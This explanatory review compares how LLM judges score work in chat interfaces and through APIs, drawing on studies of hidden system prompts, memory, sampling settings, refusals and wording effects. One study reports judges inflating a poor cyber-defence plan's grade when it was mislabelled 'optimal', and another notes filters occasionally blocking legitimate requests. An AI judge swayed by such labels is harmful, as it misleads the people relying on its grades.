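# Setting-dependent scoring bias: do LLM judges score differently in chat and through an API?

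## What an LLM judge is and what differs between chat and API

An LLM judge is a large language model used to score, classify or compare pieces of work. Teachers use such judges on essays, software companies on code, and AI researchers on the answers of other models. Some of this grading happens in a chat interface, a web page or app such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai where a person converses with a model. The rest runs through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model and receive its replies. People often treat the two as interchangeable. For example, a lecturer might try out a rubric in ChatGPT, find the marks sensible, and then have a script apply the same rubric to four hundred essays through an API. If the judge scores the same work systematically higher or lower in one setting than in the other, it has a setting-dependent scoring bias, and the script's marks may differ from those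 the lecturer would have seen in ChatGPT.

A setting here means everything surrounding the scored text and the rubric: the access route, any hidden instructions, earlier messages, the model version and the controls on how the model generates its reply. Few studies have sent the same texts to the same judge through both chat and an API and compared the scores. The providers' documentation describes how the products work, which shows where a difference could arise, but it contains no measurements of scores.

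### One text, one rubric, one score

Suppose a pupil is asked why summers are warm and writes, "The Earth's axis is tilted, so in summer our half leans towards the sun and gets closer to it." The rubric awards 10 points for the right cause with the right mechanism, 5 for the right cause with a wrong mechanism, and 1 for neither. The pupil correctly names the tilt as the cause but gets the mechanism wrong, since the warmth comes from steeper sunlight and longer days. An LLM judge given this answer, the rubric and an instruction to reply with a whole number from 1 to 10 might well reply "5". It might also reply "6", because the rubric defines only the scores 1, 5 and 10.

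Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as

E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

where x is the work under evaluation, C is the context around it, ⊕ is the way the two combine (the text may come before, after or in the middle of the instructions), P_LLM is the probability distribution from which the model generates its reply, and E is the resulting evaluation. Because the reply comes from a probability distribution, the same request can produce a 5 on one occasion and a 6 on the next. The context C, moreover, can hold more than the rubric. Gu and colleagues include in it the prompt template and, in a dialogue, the history of the conversation. A chat interface adds material to C that the person doing the grading never sees.

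A judge can also compare two texts instead of scoring one. It reads both pupils' answers in a single request and picks the better one. Some versions allow a tie, or separate a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones. The survey reports that LLM judges agree with people more closely on such comparisons than on scores. A change in severity, meaning how low a judge scores on average, also affects comparisons less. If one setting makes a judge half a point more severe on everything, every score drops and some pupils fall below the pass mark. In a comparison, the added severity applies equally to both texts, so the same one will usually win. A uniform shift between chat and API is therefore mostly a problem for single scores.

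### The same request along two routes

The teacher can paste the pupil's sentence and the rubric into a chat window, or a script can send exactly the same characters through the API. The full input and the model that receives it may already differ between the two.

A script has to name its model, either by a pinned version or by an alias. A pinned version identifies one fixed snapshot of a model, traditionally by a date in the name, as in `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001`. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a new model. A missing date is no longer a reliable sign of an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, identifiers from the Claude 4.6 generation onward have no date but are still pinned, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-5`, the short name of an older model, is an alias for its most recent dated snapshot. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* also describes snapshots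 as the way to lock in one version. According to OpenAI's *Chat Latest*, the alias `chat-latest` points to a model currently used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records the release of that alias in May 2026 and three updates by early October. A script that scored essays through `chat-latest` in September and again in November would have used two different snapshots under the same name.

In the chat window, the teacher picks a product label and the provider decides which model answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the model depends on the subscription. Users on the Free and Go plans get GPT-5.6 Luna. Subscribers who select GPT-6 get GPT-6 Sol at the ordinary thinking levels and, on plans that include it, GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level. When a subscriber to the $200 plan uses up the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically continues with GPT-5.6 Thinking,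 so one model could mark the first essays in a large batch and another the last. OpenAI says ChatGPT can also switch models automatically for safety.

This makes it hard to say which API model is "the same" as a given chat model. To compare seven chat products with APIs, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, paired each product with the closest API identifier they could find from documentation, interface labels and release notices. For example, they paired "GPT 5.3 Instant" with `gpt-5.3-chat-latest`. They describe the matching as approximate because providers do not generally reveal which checkpoint (saved state of the model's weights) produced a particular chat reply.

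Pinning a model version doesn't guarantee identical behaviour. Anthropic guarantees fixed weights for each model identifier but warns that the surrounding systems, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, can change and occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI reported a larger change in its September 2026 changelog. It had fixed an image-encoding fault that degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood pictures, and it advised developers who used image inputs to rerun their evaluations. A judge reading scanned handwriting could have scored differently after the fix, even though the model name stayed the same.

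The next layer is the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message and often invisible in a chat interface. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the Claude apps begin every conversation with one, which supplies up-to-date information and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. It also states that Anthropic's updates to this prompt do not apply to the API. Developers using the API write their own system prompt if they want one, and without one the model gets none of the chat instructions. For current models, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core chat prompt, which applies in some chats with web search turned off. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the published texts also omit the descriptions of tools that the model receives.

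Much of the text in published system prompts has no obvious connection with grading. The prompt for Claude Opus 5, for example, lists Anthropic's products and their API names. But general instructions can still change specific behaviour. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, the model handled harmful requests better on Claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. This result doesn't show whether a chat prompt changes the mark a model gives a school essay, which can only be determined by comparing scores.

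Memory and earlier messages can add far more text to the model's input than a system prompt does. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on plan and region. ChatGPT selects what seems relevant to each response. It may show a list of sources below a reply, but that list may not include every factor. If a teacher once complained in a chat about lax marking, ChatGPT might therefore draw on that complaint when scoring essays months later. If the teacher submits twelve essays in a single chat, the model's input for the twelfth also includes the previous eleven and their scores.

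By contrast, an ordinary API request contains only the messages that the script sends with it. If the script sends each essay separately, the judge gets a fresh context each time, with no earlier messages, memory or scores. A developer can add history, but has to do so deliberately. Chat users can come close to a fresh context, but opening a temporary chat is not enough on its own. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a Personalized temporary chat can still use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins, while an Unpersonalized one leaves them out. The user must choose between them before sending the first message. Even in an Unpersonalized chat, ChatGPT may use limited information from earlier conversations for safety purposes.

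A chat product may search the web or run code before it answers. In an API call, the developer decides which tools to offer the model, and a plain scoring script usually offers none. A judge that looks up the cause of the seasons is doing a different task from one that relies on the rubric and its training. For their comparison, Wang and colleagues turned off the platforms' tools in ChatGPT and Claude. They could not turn off web search in Gemini, so they began each prompt with a request not to use it, which is a weaker control and also changes the prompt.

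Temperature, the parameter that controls how random a model's word choices are, used to be the best-known difference between chat and API. Chat users could not change it, while developers could set it to zero to make scores more repeatable. That advantage has largely gone on the newest models. OpenAI accepts no custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra and no longer returns its log probabilities, which would show how close the judge came to writing 6 instead of 5. For other GPT-6 models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers should remove the temperature setting unless they have switched reasoning off, which GPT-6.1 Sol does not permit. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* say that a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error if it sets temperature. Several current judges therefore cannot be run at temperature zero, as older advice recommends.

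Reasoning effort, which is how much a model works through a problem before it answers, is now the main control. Developers can set GPT-6.1 Sol to low, medium, high, xhigh or max, with medium as the default. ChatGPT's options are Instant, Medium, High and Extra High, but the choice depends on the subscription. Plus subscribers can go up to High, while Free and Go users have only one option for harder questions, named Think. Thinking is always on for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists medium effort for Opus 5.5 and high for Fable 5.2. Similar labels in chat and the API do not guarantee equal settings. Wang and colleagues matched Gemini 3 Flash's "Fast" mode to the API model at a low thinking level and its "Thinking" mode to the same model at a high one, but this pairing too was their best match.

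Chat and the API also differ in how the judge returns its score. ChatGPT can mix text with visuals and interactive elements, and some may still appear even with OpenAI's setting for reducing them. The teacher reads the reply and works out the mark, even when it says "somewhere between 5 and 6". A script needs a reply that a program can read, so a developer can use OpenAI's Structured Outputs to require a fixed form, such as one whole number in a field named "score". OpenAI's Decisions API returns typed answers to as many as 400 questions per request. If the form holds only a whole number, the judge can't give a half mark or write an explanation before the score. An evaluator comparing the two routes therefore has to decide how to turn a conversational reply into a number before looking at the results.

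Filters can prevent a judge from returning a score. ChatGPT runs real-time checks, and OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards on biological and cybersecurity requests can occasionally affect legitimate ones. API users face filters too. Anthropic returns refusals with a category such as "bio", and OpenAI monitors some GPT-6 Astra requests for misaligned behaviour and can stop a conversation for review. If the chat route refuses to grade six microbiology papers that the API grades harshly, the chat average will look more lenient even if no paper scored higher there. A fair comparison uses only texts scored through both routes and reports refusals separately.

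The developer controls more of these layers than the chat user, but cannot be confident of recreating the chat product with them. Wang and colleagues tried system prompts, sampling settings and reasoning settings, but did not reliably reproduce chat behaviour through the API.

### Defining the setting effect

The expected score of a text in a setting, E[score | setting], is the average that the judge would give if it scored that text in that setting a very large number of times. The setting effect is the average difference between the two expected scores over a group of texts:

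setting effect = mean over texts of ( E[score | chat] − E[score | API] )

A positive value means the judge is more lenient in chat. Suppose five chat runs give the sentence about summer 6, 5, 6, 6 and 7, and five API runs give it 5, 5, 6, 5 and 5. The averages are 6.0 and 5.2, so the estimated difference for this text is 0.8 points. If a second text averages 7.2 in chat and 6.8 through the API, its difference is 0.4, and the estimated setting effect is the average of the two differences, 0.6.

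The scores within each group of five differ even though the request and the setting stayed the same. This run-to-run variation can easily hide the setting effect or reverse its apparent direction. A teacher who made only the second chat run and the third API run would have seen a 5 in chat and a 6 through the API, and would have concluded that chat was stricter.

The setting effect also differs from error against human scores. If an experienced teacher gives the sentence a 4, the judge is 2.0 points too lenient in chat and 1.2 too lenient through the API. If the teacher gives it a 6, the chat score is right on average and the API score is 0.8 too low. The settings differ by 0.8 in both cases, because subtracting one error from the other cancels out the human score. An evaluator can therefore measure a setting effect without human scores, but needs them to know which setting is more accurate.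 A judge with no setting effect may still be equally wrong in both settings.

The average can also hide important changes in individual scores. If chat raises the scores of strong essays by a point and lowers those of weak ones by a point, and the group contains equal numbers of each, the setting effect is zero even though individual pupils gain or lose a point. It is therefore worth looking at the differences for individual texts as well as their mean.

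### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The lecturer's observation that ChatGPT marks half a point higher than the script could relate to any of three questions, and each needs a different test.

The route question is whether a judge scores differently in chat and through an API when all visible inputs are equal. To answer it, a tester uses the same texts and rubric, the closest matching model and effort level, a fresh context and no tools in both settings. Any remaining score gap must come from what the tester cannot see or match, such as the hidden system prompt, the routing or an undisclosed difference in the model.

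The typical-use question is whether an ordinary chat session gives different scores from an ordinary scripted call, with no attempt to match their conditions. The chat user pastes in essay after essay with memory on and whatever model the plan provides, while the script sends each essay alone to a pinned model version and collects only a number. The answer can be yes even if the answer to the route question is no. In that case, opening a new chat for each essay might remove most of the gap. The answer also depends on what counts as ordinary use, so a result based on one school's habits need not hold for another's.

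The audience question is whether a judge scores differently when the prompt suggests that a person will read its answer. A message such as "my daughter worked all weekend on this, what would you give it?" suggests a reader with feelings about the answer, while a bare template with a field for the score suggests a program. An experimenter can test this contrast entirely through the API by changing only the wording. A difference in scores would show that wording has an effect, but it would help explain a gap between chat and API only if real chat sessions contain more of these cues than real scripts do.

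The evidence addresses some of these questions more directly than others. Audits that send identical prompts through both chat and an API come closest to answering the route question, but they mostly measure whether a model answers correctly. A model can become less accurate on test questions without grading more harshly or leniently. Experiments on conversation history, output format or sampling test individual features of typical use, usually only through an API. Studies of the audience question vary the wording of a request and seldom involve a chat product.

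## The same scoring request sent through chat and through the API

In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) directly tested whether scores differ between chat and the API. They had the same models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which makes Grok, score the same text many times in each setting. The researchers wanted to know whether chatbots lend credibility to pseudo-science, so the text was a short claim about human evolution rather than an essay or code. The models still acted as judges, so the study is evidence about scores in both settings.

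### A contested statement and two controls

The prompt told the model to act as an impartial scientific evaluator, rely only on current peer-reviewed evidence, and ignore political and moral considerations. It asked for one whole number from 0 (completely unreliable) to 100 (fully supported by scientific consensus), with no explanation. One of three statements followed.

The target statement condensed the argument of Frank Salter, a writer popular on the far right. It extends kin selection, the accepted idea that evolution can favour helping relatives who share one's genes, to whole ethnic populations and concludes that migration and mixing erode an evolutionary benefit. Mainstream evolutionary biologists reject this extension. Scarso and colleagues explain that genetic variation within ethnic groups is comparable to variation between them, so such groups do not function as extended families.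 The other two statements were controls: a textbook description of natural selection, which should score near 100, and a claim that children inherit the muscles their parents built through exercise, which should score near 0.

For the API, the researchers wrote scripts that set the temperature to 0 and sent each request 20 to 30 times in random order. For chat, they typed the prompts by hand into the standard free version of each product. They used two accounts per model in different browsers, cleared the cache between sessions and opened a new chat for every run. They collected scores in four rounds: 27 October–3 November 2025, 8–11 November 2025, 23–24 November 2025 and 14–15 February 2026. The first two rounds covered four models. The last two covered about twenty or more through the API and eight or nine through chat.

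The researchers first sent their API requests through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. They stopped using it when the scores it returned differed by up to 10 points from those returned by the providers' own APIs. Scores may therefore depend on whether an evaluator's script uses such a service or calls the provider directly, even when no chat scores are involved.

### The February 2026 scores

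The table gives the February scores for the target statement. The standard deviation (SD) shows how far single runs typically fell from the average, and a positive difference means the judge was more lenient in chat.

| Model | Chat minus API | API average (SD) | Chat average (SD) | Range in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −69.5 | 75.0 (1.6) | 5.5 (14.4) | 0–42 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −29.8 | 48.8 (10.9) | 19.0 (4.7) | 10–25 |
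| GPT-5.2 Chat | −2.8 | 24.5 (3.2) | 21.7 (4.9) | 15–30 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.6 | 20.0 (0.0) | 20.6 (4.0) | 15–25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +2.0 | 15.0 (0.0) | 17.0 (4.8) | 12–23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +6.7 | 30.0 (0.0) | 36.7 (8.4) | 20–50 |
| Grok 4 (0709) | +9.4 | 24.2 (7.1) | 33.7 (12.5) | 20–65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +20.7 | 15.0 (0.0) | 35.7 (14.4) | 15–60 |

Some of these differences are too small to distinguish from run-to-run variation. Grok 4.1 Fast's chat average comes from fifteen runs. If the others do too, the standard error of Claude Sonnet 4.5's chat average (the likely error from averaging so few runs) is 4.8 divided by the square root of 15, or about 1.2 points. Its difference of 2.0 points could then easily be due to chance, as could the differences for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Chat. Gemini 3 Pro's standard error would be about 3.7 points, less than a fifth of its difference, so chance is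 unlikely to explain that difference and even less likely to explain Grok 4.1 Fast's.

Even where the average scores agree, a single chat score is less reliable than a single API score. GPT-5.2 gave the statement a 20 in every API run, but its chat scores ranged from 15 to 25.

The differences have no common direction. Five of the eight pairings were more lenient in chat and three were stricter. Averaged over all eight, chat scores were 7.8 points lower, but without Grok 4.1 Fast they were 1.0 point higher. Earlier rounds were just as mixed. In early November, GPT-4.1 averaged 34.7 through the API and 12.6 in chat, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the statement 8 to 9 points higher in chat. No single correction for chat scores would therefore suit all of these judges, and one based on Grok 4.1 Fast would make Gemini's mismatch much worse. Accuracy on test questions was more consistent in the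 audit by Wang and colleagues, where every product did worse on average in chat than through the API.

All the judges agreed on the controls in every round, both in chat and through the API. They gave the textbook statement averages of 95 to 100 and the muscle-inheritance statement averages of 0 to 5. Scarso and colleagues conclude that ignorance of basic biology cannot explain the disagreements about the target. However, the controls are a weaker test of severity because their scores are at the ends of the scale. A judge that gives 98 has almost no room to become more lenient, while one that gives 50 can move far in either direction. Most essays and papers fall in the middle, where the study tested only the target statement.

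Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 5.5 in chat, but thirteen of the fifteen runs returned 0 and the other two returned 40 and 42. In one run the model wrote 40 and then added a 0 in the same reply. Scarso and colleagues read the zeros as a breakdown, partly because the two slower Grok options in chat, which reason before answering, never returned a 0. But if the chat product had simply lost the ability to return a proper number, the textbook statement used as a control should have received zeros too, and it scored close to 100. Something about the target statement seems to have triggered the zeros, perhaps through a filter or a hidden instruction. They might also be harsh verdicts, since 0 is a legitimate score for an unreliable claim. The prompt forbade explanations, so we can't tell from the replies which explanation is right.

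### Chat scores that moved while API scores stayed put

Grok's chat scores had changed abruptly once before. In the round that ended on 3 November 2025, Grok 4's chat scores for the target statement ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33.2. In the round that began five days later, they ranged from 70 to 75 and averaged 71.0. Through the API, Grok 4 averaged 24.8 in both rounds, so the change in chat scores alone raised the estimated setting effect for this statement from 8.4 points to 46.2.

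xAI published no explanation. On 7 November Elon Musk, who runs the company, had reposted a message that cited internal sources about an update to Grok's system prompts. A new hidden prompt is therefore a plausible cause, but the numbers also fit a change of model. Later that month, Grok 4 Fast gave the statement exactly 70 in all twenty API runs, much closer to the new chat average than Grok 4's own API scores were. xAI may have started to answer chat users with a Fast model. Scarso and colleagues say they do not know what changed.

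By 23–24 November the model in the default Grok chat was Grok 4.1 Fast, which averaged 71.7 in chat and 74.8 through the API. An evaluator who tested both that week would have seen a gap of about three points and might reasonably have treated chat and the API as interchangeable. But in February, most chat replies were 0, while the API average was still 75.0.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers called through a pinned API version, showed a smaller shift. Its API score was 15 in every run in both late November and February, while its chat scores were 8 to 9 points higher in November and 2 points higher in February. Pinning the version kept the API model steady but could not prevent changes in the chat product. A measured difference between chat and API scores therefore needs a date and may not last three months.

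### Refusals through one route only

Two models sometimes refused to score the target statement, one only in chat and the other only through the API. In late November, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all fifteen chat runs, on the grounds that a number would lend scientific credibility to a framing built on contested and ideological claims. Through the API, it gave the statement a 25 every time. GPT-5.1 Chat refused only through the API, in 6 of 20 runs in November and 3 of 20 in February, even though the temperature was 0.

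Neither model refused to score a control. Scarso and colleagues regard refusal as the most defensible response to the target statement, since any score places it on the same scale as established science. They are troubled that later versions stopped refusing. GPT-5.2 Chat did not refuse in any of its 20 API runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the target statement a 15 in chat, where Opus 4.1 had always refused to score it.

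Comparing average scores misses this behavior. Claude Opus 4.1 has an API average of 25 but no chat average, so a table of score differences has to leave it out, even though no other judge behaved more differently in the two settings. GPT-5.1 Chat's November average of 17.5 covers only the fourteen runs that produced a number.

### How much of the difference comes from the route

The design leaves several explanations open besides the hidden instructions and filters of a chat product. One is temperature, which the researchers could fix only in the API. It can shift an average as well as the spread around it. As a simplified example, suppose a judge has a 55% chance of answering 15, a 25% chance of answering 35 and a 20% chance of answering 60. At temperature 0 it always gives the likeliest answer, 15. If it instead samples according to those chances, its average is

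0.55 × 15 + 0.25 × 35 + 0.20 × 60 = 29

The averages differ by 14 points even though the model and the prompt are the same. Gemini 3 Pro's scores follow a somewhat similar pattern. It gave 15 in every API run and between 15 and 60 in chat, so sampling could account for part of its 20.7-point difference. Grok 4.1 Fast doesn't fit the pattern, because its most common answer in chat was 0. If 75 is its most likely answer, a higher temperature should produce more stray numbers around 75, but 75 should still come up most often.

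A second difficulty is making sure that the chat and API scores come from the same model. OpenAI offered GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1 Chat as separate API models, and in late November they averaged 35.9 and 17.5 on the target statement. An evaluator who compared a chat reply from one with API scores from the other could have mistaken this 18-point gap for an effect of the route. In February the order was reversed for their successors, with GPT-5.2 averaging 20.0 and GPT-5.2 Chat 24.5. Reasoning settings also need to match, because switching reasoning on lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's API average from 75.0 to 48.8.

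At least one pairing in the February table is doubtful for this reason. The table puts a chat average of 33.7 beside Grok 4 (0709), but that average belongs to a chat option named Grok Expert, for which the researchers list no API identifier. The 9.4-point difference may therefore be between two different models.

The study's remaining weakness is its choice of texts. Only one falls in the informative part of the scale, and it is politically explosive, the sort of content for which a provider is likely to add safety instructions or filters to a chat product. Those additions would have less effect on the scoring of an essay about the causes of summer. The study therefore shows that a judge's chat and API scores can differ by 20 points or more on a 100-point scale, but not how often that happens in ordinary grading. The newest models it tested also predate the GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 families.

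### Cyber-defence plans graded through both routes

In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) asked language models to grade plans for defending computer networks. Each task used an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder could take towards a target. Each step came with a list of security controls, such as multi-factor authentication, that would make it harder. A plan was a selection of controls that fitted a budget.

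The judges saw eight plans for each budget. An optimisation program produced one by choosing the controls that left the attacker's best path with the lowest chance of success. Four came from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two more followed simple rules. "Greedy" selected the most effective controls regardless of their position, and "Coverage" selected those that applied to the most steps, however well they worked. The last was deliberately poor, using most of the budget but still leaving the network exposed. Seven attack scenarios, including ransomware and the theft of payment-card data, yielded 27 combinations of graph and budget.

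The four judges were Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT-5.2. They saw the plans under neutral names, "defender_A" to "defender_H", and graded each one from "excellent" to "very bad". Malacaria and Zhang converted these grades to a scale from 6 to 1. The optimal plan averaged 4.82. The plans from the four language models scored between 4.29 and 4.63, Coverage scored 3.91, Greedy 3.55 and the poor plan 1.76.

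The researchers then used the same prompts and scenarios to check whether access through a chat interface changed the results. They were concerned that a chat product might draw on earlier conversations. They report broadly similar rankings through chat and the API, with only minor variations in scores.

No table or appendix supports this finding. The paper does not report the chat scores, the size of the "minor" variation, the number of chat runs, or whether memory was off. In the main evaluation, each judge received each attack graph once, with all its budgets in one request. If the chat check followed the same plan, it had no repeated runs from which to estimate run-to-run variation. It is also somewhat unclear whether the check compared strategies or evaluations, because the passage opens with the question of whether the two routes yield different strategies but ends with a result about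 evaluations.

The grading design would also have hidden much of any effect of the setting. Each judge saw all eight plans together, with instructions to grade them comparatively and use at least three or four different grades per budget. A judge that became harsher in chat could not easily mark every plan down under those instructions. Averaging over four judges can also cancel out opposite shifts, such as those of Gemini and Grok in the pseudo-science study. A single judge that scores one text at a time could therefore still differ considerably between chat and the API, even if a panel's rankings are similar in both.

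Rankings can also remain "broadly similar" while plans with close scores swap places. The plans from Grok and ChatGPT were only 0.05 points apart, whereas more than three points separated the optimal plan from the poor one. A modest difference between chat and API scoring could therefore reorder the middle of the ranking without changing the top or bottom. That would matter to someone choosing between two good plans, but hardly to someone weeding out bad ones.

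In a different part of the project, Malacaria and Zhang asked models to write a program that solves the defence problem. They chose the chat apps over the API for this because, citing earlier research, they expected the software around the model to produce noticeably stronger code. A chat app may well help a model write a program while barely changing the grades it gives, but the paper reports no scores that could test the effect on grades.

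### Wording and labels had larger effects

The same paper does report numbers for changes to the request itself. In the main evaluation, the prompt told judges to assess how much each plan reduced risk, defined as the attacker's chance of success along the most dangerous path. In a second version, Malacaria and Zhang dropped the reference to risk reduction and asked about each plan's strengths and weaknesses, with attention to the effectiveness of its controls, its use of the budget and its coverage of attack paths. The average for Greedy rose from 3.55 to 3.92, entirely because ChatGPT now gave it very high grades. The other three judges scored much as before. The optimal plan fell to 4.59 and lost first place to Gemini's plan.

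A third version kept the new wording, replaced the verbal grades with numbers and no longer required a wide range of scores. Many plans then received similar scores. Greedy scored 4.55 and the poor plan 3.32, and the gap between the optimal and the poor plan shrank from 3.06 points to 1.42. The judges also showed a preference that had not appeared with the verbal grades. In the payment-card scenario, they all favoured Gemini's plan because it included point-to-point encryption, a well-known defence against card theft that covered the paths in that graph less well than other controls did.

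Labels had a stronger effect still. When the authors renamed the poor plan "optimal defender" and left its contents alone, its average rose from 1.76 to 3.44, a third of the distance between the lowest and highest grades. The same label lifted the truly optimal plan by 0.98 points, and the label "poor strategy" lowered it by 0.44. The authors repeated the misleading label with all three versions of the task:

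| Task given to the judges | Poor plan, neutral name | Poor plan named "optimal" | Optimal plan, neutral name | Poor plan scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction, verbal grades | 1.76 | 3.44 | 4.82 | 26% |
| General strengths, verbal grades | 2.17 | 4.40 | 4.59 | 43% |
| General strengths, numbers | 3.32 | 5.30 | 4.74 | 71% |

The last column shows how often the mislabelled plan received a strictly higher score than the truly optimal one. The judges usually did not score it higher when given the precise instruction to assess risk, but usually did when the task was vaguer and they could choose the numbers freely. Gemini changed most, scoring the mislabelled plan higher in 19% of cases in the first version and 82% in the third.

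Not every label affected scores this much. Malacaria and Zhang also swapped the names of the language models, so that ChatGPT's plan appeared as Claude's, Claude's as Gemini's, and so on. When a plan carried the judge's own name, the average change in score across the four judges was zero, although ChatGPT raised such plans by 0.33 points and Gemini lowered them by 0.26.

These experiments varied only the request, but they bear on the question of typical use. A chat user might type "here is my optimal plan, how good is it?", while a script might send the plan as "defender_C" with a definition of risk. On this evidence, the wording alone could move the score by more than a point out of six. The effect of using chat or the API was apparently smaller in the same study, but we can't tell by how much without a figure for it.

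Removing material from the prompt also changed the scores. A further test replaced the names of the security controls with codes and removed the attack graph. Greedy's average score rose from 3.77 with the graph to 5.42 without it, while the optimal plan's fell from 4.77 to 4.31. Without the attack paths, the judges favored plans whose controls were individually strong. Chat and API pipelines can differ in the same way, since a chat user often uploads a whole document and a script sends extracted text.

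### Research papers and essays scored by both routes

Comparisons in other fields are less controlled. Medical rating appears to have none that send the same scoring request through both chat and the API. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) is the closest in form, but it compares seven models' answers to personality questionnaires, in which the models rate themselves rather than texts.

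The information scientist Mike Thelwall has had 51 of his own research articles scored through both chat and the API. For *Can ChatGPT evaluate research quality?* (2024), he uploaded them to a customised version of ChatGPT running GPT-4 and obtained fifteen scores for each article. Its instructions contained the criteria of the UK's Research Excellence Framework, which rates research from 1* to 4*. For *Evaluating research quality with Large Language Models* (2025), he sent the same articles through the API thirty times each, with similar criteria in the system prompt.

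The distribution of the 765 chat scores implies an average of about 3.26. Through the API, GPT-4o averaged 3.16 when given the articles' text without tables, figures and references, and 2.99 when given only titles and abstracts. Thelwall's own scores averaged 2.75. Scoring in chat looks slightly more lenient than scoring through the API, by 0.10 points when the API input was the articles' text and 0.27 points when it was only titles and abstracts.

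That difference can't be attributed to using chat rather than the API, because the model and the input also changed. The chat judge was GPT-4 and read complete PDF or Word files, while the API judge was GPT-4o and read stripped text. Even among the API runs, such changes shifted scores enough to matter. Giving a model the longer text instead of the abstract raised its average score by 0.17 to 0.29 points, and switching models while keeping the abstracts changed the average by up to 0.24 points.

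Thelwall also extracted scores differently from the chat and API replies. When a chat reply contained no clear score, he could ask a follow-up question such as "Give an exact REF score". For the API replies, a program searched for known patterns, took the midpoint when the model gave a range, and prompted him for help only when its rules failed.

His first attempt at the chat half also shows how ordinary use can differ from a controlled test. He uploaded one article after another to the same chat, hoping the model would calibrate its scores, but it returned long runs of the same score. The problem stopped when he opened a new chat for each article. If he had kept the original procedure, conversation history would have been another difference between his two studies.

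A similar pair of scores from essay marking has the same weakness. Nishihara, Ueda and Kiyonaga, in *LLM-Empowered Essay Scoring Methods Integrated with ChatGPT and GPT API*, used sixteen sample essays and their published examiners' scores from IELTS, an English test marked in half-point steps up to 9. They used GPT-4 in chat and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a temperature of 0.2, through the API. With their original prompt, 30 of 48 chat scores (63%) fell within half a point of the examiner's. With more detailed instructions, which had the model list errors and weigh their severity, 14 of 16 API scores (88%) fell within that margin.

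Most of the API's apparent advantage in those figures came from the prompt. When Nishihara and colleagues rewrote the improved instructions as a chat prompt, 44 of 48 chat scores (92%) came within half a point of the examiner's. Closeness to the examiner doesn't show whether scores were harsher through chat or the API, because a score half a point too high counts the same as one half a point too low. The paper does not report average scores by route.

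The chat and API versions also calculated the overall score differently. IELTS combines four marks into an overall score with its own rounding rule, and ChatGPT sometimes got the rounding wrong. The researchers corrected the mistakes they noticed. In the API version, Python code did the arithmetic. A teacher who copies the overall score from a chat window may therefore record a different number than a script would, even if the judge gave the same four marks in both.

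The same request can produce replies in different forms in chat and through the API. In the CARES Blog's *How to Grade Essays with ChatGPT*, a grading prompt produced a sentence in ChatGPT but only "4" through the API. The blog suggests that the API may interpret the prompt more directly, or that the difference may be random. One reply from each isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

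## Audits of how chatbots and APIs answer the same prompts

In these audits, researchers assess a model's answers to questions or requests for advice. The model is not grading work, so differences between its chat and API answers are only indirect evidence about the scores it would give. But the audits are much larger than the direct comparisons of scores, and some control the conditions more tightly. They can show whether a model behaves differently in chat and through an API, and whether one setting makes it more agreeable, which could also make it a more lenient judge.

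### Seven chat products on nine sets of questions

Wang and colleagues ran the largest audit of accuracy, testing two ChatGPT models, three Claude models and two modes of Gemini 3 Flash between March and May 2026. Six of their nine benchmarks cover general abilities such as school science, arithmetic and common sense. Chat products are slow to test, so the researchers used 858 especially informative questions out of 28,659. They added 200 questions on social stereotypes (the BBQ benchmark), 200 expert-level factual questions (AA-Omniscience) and 100 pairs of stories about personal quarrels (AITA).

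Software typed each prompt into the chat page, with memory and other personalisation turned off. It waited until every chat and API session was ready, then submitted the prompt to all of them within seconds, so a model update was unlikely to fall between a chat answer and the API answer it was compared with. The researchers repeated everything five times, reduced the replies to plain text and extracted the answers from chat and API replies in the same way.

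Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in chat, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. Among the 63 combinations of product and benchmark, the API was significantly more accurate in 40. Chat was significantly more accurate in 2, both involving GPT 5.3 Instant. The average gap was 0.3 points on the science questions and 11.9 on AITA, where "accuracy" has a special meaning. Without AITA, the average gap across benchmarks falls from 3.5 points to 2.4.

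Chat answers were also less consistent. Two runs of the same question had the same outcome, both right or both wrong, 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% in chat. Part of this difference may simply follow from the lower accuracy. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, independently in each run, two runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

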